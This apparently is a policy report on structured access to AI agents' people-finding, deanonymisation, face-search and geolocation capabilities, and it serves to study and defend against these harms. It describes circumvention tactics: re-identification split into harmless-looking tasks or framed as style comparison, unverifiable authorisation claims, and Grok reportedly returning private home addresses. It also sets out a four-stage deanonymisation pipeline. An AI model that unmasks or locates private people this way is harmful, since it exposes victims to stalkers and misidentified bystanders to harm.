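# Structured access for identification and search capabilities in AI agents

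## What structured access is and which capabilities it would restrict

Structured access lets people use an AI capability through a controlled service without giving them the means to copy or alter it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described this as an emerging practice and gave the early example of GPT-3, a language model that approved customers could use only through OpenAI's interface. The same approach could protect personal privacy by restricting the ability of AI systems with web search to find a named person's home address, identify a face in a photograph, or work out who writes under a pseudonym. The provider would offer these capabilities only to users it had checked, for stated purposes, and would record their use.

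An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps and uses tools such as web search to complete a task. Three people could ask the same agent to find the same woman. The first is a process server with a court summons to deliver to her. The second is her brother, who lost touch with her years ago and wants to see her again. The third is her former partner, who was violent and whom she moved away to escape.

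All of them might type her name and the word "address", which is a realistic way to use these systems. When Futurism, a technology news site, tested the chatbot Grok on the names of private individuals in late 2025, its most basic prompt was a first name, a last name and "address". Such a prompt can be identical whether the user plans a lawsuit, a reunion or an assault. Asking for a reason is of limited help, because the former partner can claim to be her brother.

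A provider that judges requests by their text alone can either answer everyone, which gives the former partner the address, or train the model to decline, which also turns away the process server and the brother. Futurism found that Grok usually answered such requests, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable ones.

Both dangerous and lawful users are real. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, recounts how abusive people have for decades located their victims through data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records, and then stalked, assaulted and sometimes murdered them. It also quotes a ChatGPT answer that lists lawyers, process servers, courts and licensed private investigators as the people to approach when there is a legitimate legal reason to find someone.

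Some researchers therefore propose checking the user as well as the request. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. Safety systems that try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation rely on what the user says, which may be false. Wybitul proposes that providers look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as identity documents, institutional affiliations and government certificates. The proposal is high-level, and he did not test it.

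The argument applies only partly to people-finding. A biosafety certificate is evidence that its holder can handle dangerous material responsibly, and a process server may have a licence that provides similar evidence. The brother and the former partner can each offer only an identity document, and both documents would be genuine. Identifying the former partner might deter him and would give the police a lead afterwards, but the provider still wouldn't know why he wants the address.

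### The capabilities in question

Definitions of an AI agent vary in how much independence they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an agent as a system that performs complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". For finding people, the most important tool is search. The agent runs a query, uses the results to choose the next one, and continues until it has an answer or reaches a limit.

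In people-finding, the user starts with a person's name and tries to locate them or learn private details, such as a home address. Much of this information was public long before language models existed, in property registers, court filings and voter rolls, but it took effort to obtain. Sherman writes that someone looking for a paper record had to know roughly where the person lived, go to a government building, complete the paperwork and perhaps wait. Data brokers digitised such records and linked them to names, so a user with a name now needs only a few dollars and the person's approximate age.

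*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that agents with search sharply lower the barrier to gathering and combining scattered personal information, both for legitimate users and for stalkers with no technical skill. Besides addresses, its examples include the names of pets, which people often use as answers to security questions, and the former names of transgender people.

Re-identification means finding the real name behind a text, account or photo that doesn't show one. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) studies one form of it, the linking of an anonymised interview transcript to a named individual. Deleting names from a transcript does not guarantee anonymity, because a job, a town and an unusual project may together fit only one person. Suppose the woman in the example writes on a forum, under a pseudonym, about leaving a violent man. Her former partner can paste the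 posts into an agent and ask who wrote them, without asking where she lives.

Face search software takes an image of a face, compares it with an indexed collection of other faces, and returns the likely matches with a name or a link. The check that unlocks a phone instead compares one face with one stored record to determine whether they match. A face search can find only the people in its collection, so whoever assembles the collection decides who can be found.

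These capabilities can be used in sequence. A user can get a name from a photo and then an address from the name, so a rule that covered only the address search would still give a determined user most of what they need to find the address.

Identification systems can also fail in more than one way. Precision is the share of a system's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of all targets that it correctly identifies. Low recall mostly disappoints the user, but low precision can lead a violent man to a stranger's home, so poor performance does not make a people-finding tool safe.

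### Controls on use, and controls that protect them

Shevlane defines structured access by two aims, each with its own set of controls. The developer tries to prevent harmful use of a system, whether intended or not, and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying the system or building their own version.

Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, when and how. A developer can build them into the software, for instance by training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, or by adding a second model that filters the output. It can also build them into the procedure for accessing the system. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illness. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged, vet its customers, and deny access to anyone who wants to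 use it for diagnosis.

For the agent in the example, a software-level control might be a refusal, or a filter that strips street addresses from answers. A procedural control might be a check of the process server's licence. A filter alone would treat the process server and the former partner identically, because it works on text and both send the same text, so telling them apart requires a procedure outside the conversation.

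Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from bypassing the use controls by altering or copying the model. A user who has a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. With the training code and data, the user can rerun the training without the parts that penalised unsafe behaviour. Even someone who sees only a model's answers can collect enough of them to train an imitation, a technique called model stealing. To prevent this, developers keep weights and code private, secure their servers, and cap each customer's queries.

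Shevlane thinks that publishing part of a system and holding back the dangerous part rarely works. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was often offensive. The researchers released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users could then do nothing with it, while others found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole system. He argues that "how to" knowledge leaves people knowing either too little to use a technology or enough to use it however they like. But software is a tool as well as a body of information, so a developer can let people use it for certain purposes without giving them the information.

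Shevlane accepts that selective disclosure works better for plain facts, such as an address. His example is a sniffer dog, which signals explosives in a bag and reveals nothing else about the contents. A people-finding service could apply the same principle by forwarding the brother's letter and letting his sister decide whether to reply. The process server needs the address itself, because he may have to go to her door. Once he has it, the provider has much less control over the address than structured access gives it over the agent. As Shevlane says of any disclosure, nobody can take the information back, and the recipient can easily pass it on.

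### Why Shevlane prefers a hosted service

A developer can hand out copies of its software or keep the software on its own servers and let people connect. Shevlane says structured access can work either way, but he regards hosting as the standard example.

His reasons are mostly practical. On its own servers, the developer can require a login, monitor how customers use the system, limit their queries and cut off those who break the rules. It can also offer different capabilities to different kinds of customer, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 show this flexibility. The company treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged a middle group, including social media posts, case by case.

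A developer that distributes copies of a model can still use weaker versions of a few of these measures. It can issue licence keys that expire, encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or make a network so sensitive to changes in its weights that retraining ruins it. It cannot directly monitor a program that runs on somebody else's computer. Shevlane calls the effort "an uphill struggle", but worth making where a constant connection is impossible, as in self-driving cars. Hosting, however, requires infrastructure that many academic laboratories lack, and critics object that it centralises power in the hands of developers.

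Structured access does not extend to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of release options: models that outsiders cannot use, models available through an app or programming interface, models that people can download, and models released with all their data and code and no restrictions on use. Structured access applies to models offered through an app or programming interface. Once a model has been downloaded, users can remove its safeguards more easily, the developer has difficulty monitoring use, and no one can recall the copies.

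*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Anyone can also connect an open-weight model to a commercial search service, as Wen and Li did for their experiments. The model's developer then can't check who is using it, although the search company can still check its own users.

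### Google's celebrity-only face recognition

Shevlane's second early example is closer to this report's subject. In October 2019, Google began selling a face search that worked only on celebrities. According to Google Cloud's documentation, *Celebrity recognition*, the service detected a face in an image, compared it with a gallery that Google had compiled, and, if it found a match, returned the celebrity's name and the position of the face.

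According to *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019), Google's gallery held thousands of actors and athletes who made their primary living by voluntarily appearing on screen. Customers could not add anyone, even for private use, and celebrities could ask to be removed. Google could enforce this control in software because it kept the gallery itself. The procedural control was a manual review, in which customers had to show that they were an established media or entertainment company, or a partner of one, with an approved use. The terms of service also limited use of the service to professionally produced video.

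Google had commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, before the launch. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) supported the combination of measures but noted that Google had limited insight into how approved customers used the tool, so it would struggle to tell whether they kept to the terms. BSR also warned that a provider without the same controls might serve customers Google turned away.

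Google Cloud deprecated the feature in September 2024 and set its shutdown for September 2025. It was an easier case than it looks, because film studios wanted to find only famous people, so Google could make its face search much safer by limiting whom it could find. The process server and the brother are looking for a private person. Leaving her out of the gallery would protect her from the former partner but make the search useless to the process server and the brother, so a provider that wants to serve them has to rely far more on procedure.

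Proposals for structured access often include three procedural controls. Credentialed access reserves a capability for people who can prove their role, for example with a professional licence. It usually relies on access tiers, which are levels of permitted capability that each require particular checks. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity, and sometimes their background, before service begins. A provider can also check for a permissible purpose, meaning a reason for obtaining personal records that the law or the provider's own rules accept. An audit log records who used a capability, when, for what stated reason and with what result, so that someone can review the use later.

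Evidence about how well such controls work comes largely from two related fields, face search and hacking. Public face search engines such as PimEyes have set their own limits on searches. AI companies now reserve some hacking capabilities for users they have vetted, because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from someone repairing software or from someone preparing to break into it, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains.

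## How an AI agent identifies a person, and how often it succeeds

Pseudonyms have protected people mainly because unmasking someone took so much work. An investigator had to read hundreds of posts, note each clue about a job or a town, and check them against real people one by one. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could do this alone.

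The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion forum. These users' public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who each user was. A language model then summarised each user's posts and removed anything that would reveal the person in a single search, such as names, personal websites and social media handles. It left in institutions, locations, interests and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search received the summary and had to identify the person or abstain.

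The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%, and abstained in 86 cases. Each profile cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a dedicated human investigator might need hours.

Results on Reddit depended on what people wrote about. Among 25 users of academic communities, the agent found 13 and gave 5 wrong names, a precision of 72%. Among 36 software engineers who had asked for comments on their CVs, it found 9 and gave 1 wrong name. Many had described their work in general terms, so little remained to tell them apart once the researchers removed the direct identifiers.

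The researchers could check the answers because all of these people had already revealed who they were. Lermen and colleagues admit that this makes the profiles much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links her account to her LinkedIn page has probably not been careful in her posts either, while a woman who writes about leaving a violent man may disguise her town and job. The recall of 67% is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent could identify people who are trying to hide.

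The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better, because a well-calibrated system should abstain when it finds no good match, whoever wrote the posts. They have not measured this, and the agent's precision already ranged from 72% to 90% across these three groups, although the Reddit groups were small.

One test used people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI, and Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who discussed their past research. It proposed 11 names. Nine fitted the transcripts and two contradicted them, a precision of 82%. The researchers judged the matches by hand and say they cannot fully verify them. Scientists are also unusually easy to trace because they publish their projects under their own names.

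### The four stages

When an agent searches the web, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that only compares two collections of profiles, without browsing. It searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A stalker who knows his victim's name and wants to read her pseudonymous posts would also search in this direction, from name to pseudonym.

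The system works in four stages, which the researchers call extract, search, reason and calibrate. In the extract stage, a language model reads a user's posts and writes a short biographical summary. Older methods needed structured data, such as tables of film ratings, and could do little with ordinary conversation.

In the search stage, software converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings takes little computation, so the system can rank all 89,000 accounts against one LinkedIn profile and keep the closest 100.

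The reason stage is slower. One model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely account, or none. If it picks one, a stronger model compares that account with the original profile. Two profiles might have similar embeddings because both describe a nurse in Leeds who keeps bees, but a model that reads the text can detect that one nurse qualified in 2009 and the other in 2019.

Finally, in the calibrate stage, the system gives each match a confidence score and withholds the name if the score is below a threshold the operator chose. A higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall, so the operator accepts more missed identifications in exchange for fewer wrong ones.

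Lermen and colleagues measured how much the stages contribute by comparing recall at fixed levels of precision. As a baseline, they adapted a statistical method that researchers used in 2008 to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embeddings | 26.3% | 4.4% |
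| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning doubles recall at 90% precision, where one name in ten may be wrong, and increases it tenfold at 99% precision, where only one in a hundred may be wrong. Embeddings are good at getting the right account onto the shortlist, but a high similarity score is weak evidence that a match is correct. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Later models probably do better, since letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer raised its recall at 99% precision from 36% to 45%.

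A person is somewhat harder to identify among more candidate accounts, though the effect is smaller than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million, but nobody has tested this.

People are harder to identify when they write less. In another experiment, the system had to match users across two separate sets of Reddit communities using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

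### Precision when most targets have no match

In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account somewhere in the collection. In practice, many targets have no match, because they never joined the forum or have left no trace under their real name. The system should then abstain, because any name it gives is wrong.

Lermen and colleagues express this in a formula. Let π be the share of targets who have a true match. The correct-match rate, C, is the share of those targets for whom the system returns the right person, which is the same as recall. The wrong-match rate, W, is the share of them for whom it returns somebody else. The false-alarm rate, F, concerns only targets without a match, and is the share of them for whom the system returns anyone. Then:

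Precision = πC / (πC + πW + (1 − π)F)

The numerator counts correct names, and the denominator counts all the names the system gives. As π falls, correct names become rarer and false alarms more common, even though the system hasn't changed.

The table shows what would happen if someone ran a hypothetical system on a million targets. The system has a correct-match rate of 0.45, a wrong-match rate of 0.005 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001.

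| π | Targets with a match | Correct names | Wrong matches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 990 | 81% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 45 | fewer than 1 | about 1,000 | 4% |

A developer could truthfully advertise this system as 99% precise even if most of the names it gave a customer were wrong. The customer usually doesn't know π.

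The operator can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their system kept a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. This result is weaker than it looks, because by the formula it requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, and the experiment included only 5,000 targets without a match. Even one false alarm among them would have been a rate of one in 5,000. The experiment can show that the system raised no false alarms in 5,000 attempts at a strict threshold, but not how many it would raise in a million. The researchers also warn that the measure varies widely when π is small.

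### What a wrong name does to a bystander

A false alarm links a person's name to an act or text they had nothing to do with. The harm is easiest to see in face recognition, where errors have become public.

Police arrested Robert Dillon over an attempted child abduction after facial recognition software returned him as a 93% match. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) describes a court filing which alleges that some face searches gave contradictory results, that licence plate readers had no record of his vehicles, and that the judge who signed the arrest warrant saw none of these results.

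A 93% match score generally measures how alike two images are, though it is easily mistaken for a 93% chance that the police have the right man. The chance that a match is correct also depends on how many similar faces the collection holds and on whether the culprit is in it (the π of the formula).

Members of the public also make such errors. After a masked agent of the US immigration service ICE shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, people online used Grok to remove the mask from his picture. The picture didn't show the face under the mask, so Grok generated a plausible one. Based on that image, people wrongly identified the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

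In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) tested how reliable AI reconstructions of masked faces are. They removed the lower half of 400 faces, had AI image tools fill it in, and used face recognition software to compare the results with the originals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, two photos of the same person averaged 0.71 and photos of two different people averaged 0.04. The reconstructions averaged between 0.34 and 0.52, depending on the tool.

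Another test used real photos of masked US senators. With the face-matching software set to accept one false match in a million, 52% of the reconstructed faces failed to match the right senator. Repeated attempts on the same photo produced noticeably different faces. A user who sees only one of them sees a realistic portrait, with no sign of which parts the tool invented.

### Recognising an author by style

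Lermen and colleagues' system relies mostly on the content of people's writing. Stylometry instead measures writing style, including sentence length, vocabulary range and punctuation, so it could in principle identify someone who never mentions her job or town.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that measures features of writing style and gives them to a language model, which judges whether two texts share an author. They tested it on news articles with the bylines removed. The agent first had to assemble a list of possible authors. When it used web search, its 20 candidates included the true author in 1.2% of cases. The figure rose to 78.1% when the researchers gave it a database of journalists and their earlier articles.

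Even with the database, the agent's first choice was right in only 7.8% of cases, and the true author was among its top three in 15.6%. It did much better when it only had to decide whether a particular suspect had written an article. With 500 of the suspect's earlier articles to learn from, it scored 0.827 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Half of the test articles were by the suspect, a far more favourable proportion than there would be in most real searches.

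Matching writing style is therefore a weak way to search the whole internet, but it is more useful for testing a suspicion about who wrote a text. A former partner who thinks he recognises the writer of a forum post already has a suspect, and perhaps years of her messages to compare it with. Zhang and Zhang tested only English-language news, so it is unknown whether the method works on private messages. They also used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so a current model might do better.

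### Locating a photograph

A photo can reveal where someone is even if it shows no face and carries no location data. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports that models can infer the location of ordinary images from their visual content, even with metadata removed and famous landmarks excluded.

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of a standard set of 4,536 Flickr photos within one kilometre of their true location, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. Both are general-purpose models, and neither had a database of reference photos to consult.

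GeoRanker, the best of the specialised location tools, outscored both general-purpose models, placing 32.7% of the same photos within a kilometre. But Jiang and colleagues found that its database contained other pictures by many of the same photographers, and sometimes the test photo itself, so the tool could often match a picture to its photographer's other work without recognising the place. When the researchers removed those photographers' pictures from the database, GeoRanker's score fell to 12.1%, below both general-purpose models. When they instead removed exact copies and enough random photos to reach the same database size, it scored 25.1%.

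The correction matters for structured access because it moves the risk from specialist software to products anyone can use. However, AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so the general-purpose models may have been trained on some of these public photos.

*VeilLens* (2026), a study of ways to protect photos, treats a location guess within one kilometre as street level and one within ten as city level, and counts either as a privacy failure. Even a street-level guess doesn't give an address, but how much harm a guess does depends on what the user already knows. If a man doesn't know which city his former partner moved to, the right city may be enough for him to start searching property records or local schools.

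Search tools can narrow the location further. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that examines a photo, chooses a strategy, uses tools such as web search, and refines its answer. The agent improved most over existing methods on difficult images.

### From a face to a profile

Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces, is testing an agent called InquiryIQ. Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, reports that the prototype takes a possible match from a face search and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, also describes it as extending face search into automated background research. Clearview says it has not released the tool and that a human would have to verify the results.

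Lacsina gives no accuracy figures, and results for the separate steps don't directly show how accurate they are when combined. If a face search were right nine times in ten, and an agent then found the right address for a given name nine times in ten, the two together would give the right address about 81% of the time, assuming independent errors. The agent could also make a mistaken match more convincing, because it would return the wrong person's real employer, address and friends.

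### Steps that resemble ordinary work

A provider that wants to restrict re-identification has to recognise it, which is hard to do from the wording of a request. Zhang and Zhang found that the model usually refused a direct request to deanonymise an author, but often complied when they asked it to compare the article's style with that of known authors. An earlier attack on the Anthropic interviews split re-identification into harmless-looking tasks and recovered 6 identities from 24 transcripts.

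Agents sometimes identify a person even when the user hasn't asked them to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports controlled tests in which agents worked with anonymised records and other information about the same people. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the task was framed as harmless. GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when the researchers asked for re-identification. Telling the agents to respect privacy could suppress the linking, but it also made them worse at their assigned task.

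Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic that providers can detect and block systems like theirs, because each stage resembles legitimate work. A recruiter might ask a model to summarise a candidate's career, search engines compare embeddings, and a charity merging duplicate donor records needs a model to judge whether two entries describe the same person. Re-identification consists of the same operations, applied in sequence to someone who has chosen to stay anonymous, and a user can send the model each operation as a separate request.

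## Where in an agent the restriction can be placed

Suppose the former partner types the woman's name and the word "address" into an AI agent. The provider's system first looks up what his account allows. The model then reads the request and either refuses or writes a query for a search tool, which fetches pages from people-search sites, public registers and other sources. The model reads those pages and writes an answer, which the provider can check before it reaches him.

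Someone could stop the request at any of these points, but each offers different information to base a decision on.

| Point | Information available there | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Who the user is, if the provider has checked, and how they have used the service | A vetted user with a bad purpose |
| Model's refusal | The conversation so far | A false reason, or a task split into harmless-looking requests |
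| Search tool | Every query and every result | A name the model already knows from its training |
| Data source | Which record someone wants, but rarely who wants it | The same address on another site |
| Final answer | The whole session | Details that identify a person without naming them |

### The account

Account permissions can distinguish a process server from someone looking for a former partner, even when both send the same prompt. The system checks permissions before the model reads the prompt, so a user can't gain one by telling the model a convincing story. But permissions are granted to a user rather than for a particular search. A licensed process server could use his to look up his former wife, so a later step still has to examine the request.

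AI companies already use accounts this way for other dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms in September. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is for users the company has vetted and has looser restrictions on biology and hacking. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for finding people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, such as those in national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Neither policy describes a programme that a process server or the brother could join.

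Account information can also make a model stricter. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A people-finding service could likewise refuse more requests from a user who searches for the same woman every week.

### Refusal for everyone

The large AI companies don't grant any users permission for people-finding, so most of them rely on a model that refuses everyone. An early example is deep research, an OpenAI tool that browses the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company had long trained its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address, even if the address was online. For deep research, it added new training data on privacy, put a blocklist outside the model, and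 monitored use for abuse. It tested the result on 200 synthetic prompts and 55 handwritten by staff. OpenAI didn't say what was on the blocklist.

Five months later the company released ChatGPT agent, which could also operate a web browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) set a rule that the agent should not go online to find or infer personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. In a test of privacy-invading tasks, the agent correctly refused 98.5% of the time. On a harder set of conversations, modelled on real use, 93.2% of its responses about personal data complied with OpenAI's policy. The remaining failures matter because a stalker can keep rephrasing a refused request until one response reveals the address.

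Anthropic's written rule on compiling dossiers depends on the user's purpose, while OpenAI's rule on private information depends on the consent of the person concerned. Anthropic prohibits unmasking or locating people from their anonymous activity, and compiling dossiers on them, when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, but a model can't verify that aim. Anthropic separately prohibits facial recognition and tracking a person without consent. OpenAI prohibits aggregating, monitoring or profiling people's private information "without their authorization". Read literally, that rule excludes the process server and the brother, because the woman has authorised neither of them.

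A written rule also does little unless something enforces it. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Futurism had given the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Ten queries immediately returned the person's current home address. Seven returned an old home address and four a work address. In a dozen cases Grok gave details of other people, often in a list of people with similar names. It also gave phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses without being asked. It refused outright once. At the time, the terms of service of xAI, the company behind Grok, prohibited "violating a person's privacy".

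A model that refuses a request can also direct the user to other sources. In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look. Gemini named four people-search services, one of which it described as a popular free option, and explained how to search county property records. ChatGPT at first listed only categories of source, including data brokers, but named ten brokers when he asked for them.

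Sherman's test was small, and he never gave the chatbots a name, so it can't show whether they would have searched for a particular woman. He also accepts that an ordinary search engine would lead a user to the same sites. Still, a chatbot that refuses and then recommends a data broker protects its provider more than the woman. The search then takes place on a site where the provider can't stop or record it.

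Longer conversations are a harder test. Anthropic has another model play a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm. In June 2026, it updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to match changing tactics, and in September it found that Mythos 5.1 did worse on them than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when run without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation). The system prompt on Anthropic's own website improved the model's behaviour, as did the company's other production safeguards.

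Those instructions matter to any business that builds a search product on another company's model. In single-message tests across 16 policy areas, the model facilitated the harm in 5.3% of cases without a system prompt and in 0.5% with the website's system prompt. These figures aren't specific to people-finding, but they show that the same model can be about ten times as permissive in one product as in another.

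Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. The former partner makes such a claim when he says he is her brother.

An attacker could also avoid stating his aim. Wen and Li ran two attacks on all 1,250 redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, including the scientists' interviews. In one, they told the model to identify the speaker. In the other, they asked it what kinds of public work someone in that profession would produce, then had it extract details of such work from the interview and search for works that matched. They counted a match if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. The direct attack produced 42 matches. The disguised one produced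 27, about a third fewer, and almost all of them were people the direct attack had also found. Nobody has confirmed the names.

### The search tool

If the model does not refuse, it next runs a search. Every query and result passes through the search tool, so the provider can drop people-search sites from the results or block a query that combines a private person's name with "address". OpenAI prevented ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activity. A blocklist like that might not include people-search sites, which, as Harrison Dupré notes, generally don't violate US federal privacy law.

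The effect such a restriction would have depends on how much of an agent's success comes from search. Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to measure this. Guesses about who gave a real anonymised interview can't be checked without a record of the person's identity, so they generated 822 synthetic interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives and work. A language model wrote each interview using facts from the person's public web pages, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges tried to tell the synthetic interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

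The researchers then told 15 configurations to identify the speakers. Each configuration combined a model and a reasoning setting, with or without web search. Those with search could run up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers removed r/IAmA from the results so that the agents couldn't find the original post.

The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews, and two of them used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. An interview counted as a success if the right name was anywhere among the model's candidates, so a user who had to choose one name would be right less often. The models' own confidence ratings helped with that choice. For the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only the names that a model rated as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

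Most failures happened at the search stage. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the agents identified them 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the right person in only 53.3% of interviews. A provider that kept the person out of the results would therefore prevent many identifications.

Switching off search would not prevent every identification. Without it, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified between 15% and 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and weaker model, identified 2.8%. When search was on, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash often used it only to confirm a guess. In nearly half of their correct identifications, the model put the person's name into a query before any search result had mentioned it. When the researchers reran those interviews without search, the models still made about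 80% of the identifications. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at high reasoning effort depended much more on search, and discovered a name in the results three to five times as often as they confirmed one.

These results probably understate how much a search restriction would protect the woman in the example. The people the agents were trying to identify in AgentDoxx had publicised themselves, and the agents found some professions much more easily than others. Counting only high-confidence answers, the average configuration identified 51% of professors, whose work is publicly indexed, and 6% of actors. A model is unlikely to have learned a private person's address in training, and it can't have learned one she moved to afterwards, so the agent would have to search for it.

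A search restriction also has to examine more than names, because an agent trying to identify an anonymous writer mostly searches for descriptions, such as a job combined with a town and a project. No configuration searched for the target by name in more than about 42% of interviews. Still, a query containing a private person's name, when the user never supplied one, is a useful warning that the agent has begun to unmask somebody.

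### The data source

Other organisations own the pages that the search tool fetches, and they can restrict access themselves. Sherman points out that Futurism's screenshots credited at least some of Grok's home addresses to a data broker. If that broker had removed the person's record, no agent could have found it there. But a broker typically receives the request from an AI company or a search company, without the conversation that led to it, so it cannot tell the process server from the former partner. The same address may also be on another broker's site or in a county tax register.

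For re-identification, the source includes whoever publishes the anonymous text. Wen and Li tested measures a publisher could take on a sample of 143 interviews, all drawn from those that at least one configuration had already solved. Mean accuracy therefore started at 75.1%, which is not comparable with the 47% to 48% above.

The common practice is to use software to mask names, places and organisations, but this reduced mean accuracy only to 62.0%. At least one configuration still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases with few names to mask. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered accuracy to 45.9%.

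Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, at 34.2%, but it corrupts the record a researcher wanted to share. Some models also treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name. Training a small model on records of the attacks, then using it to find and remove the most revealing phrases, gave almost the same protection, at 35.1%. That method changed 2.64% of the characters, compared with 0.42% for ordinary masking.

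Wen and Li chose a stricter control for their own data. They have not released the AgentDoxx interviews or the interviewees' names, and are designing a hosted service where other researchers could run tests under controlled access.

### The final answer

As a last step, the provider can check the answer before the user receives it. By then the provider has the request, the queries, the results and the answer, so it has the most evidence about what the agent has done, but the agent may already have found the person.

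Wen and Li's most effective defence was an instruction in the system prompt that told the model not to identify anyone or do anything that could help identify them. On the same 143 interviews, it reduced mean accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than any change to the text did, but behaviour varied widely around that average.

| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Interviews where the search results still contained the name |
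|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (high effort) | 95.1% | 0.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

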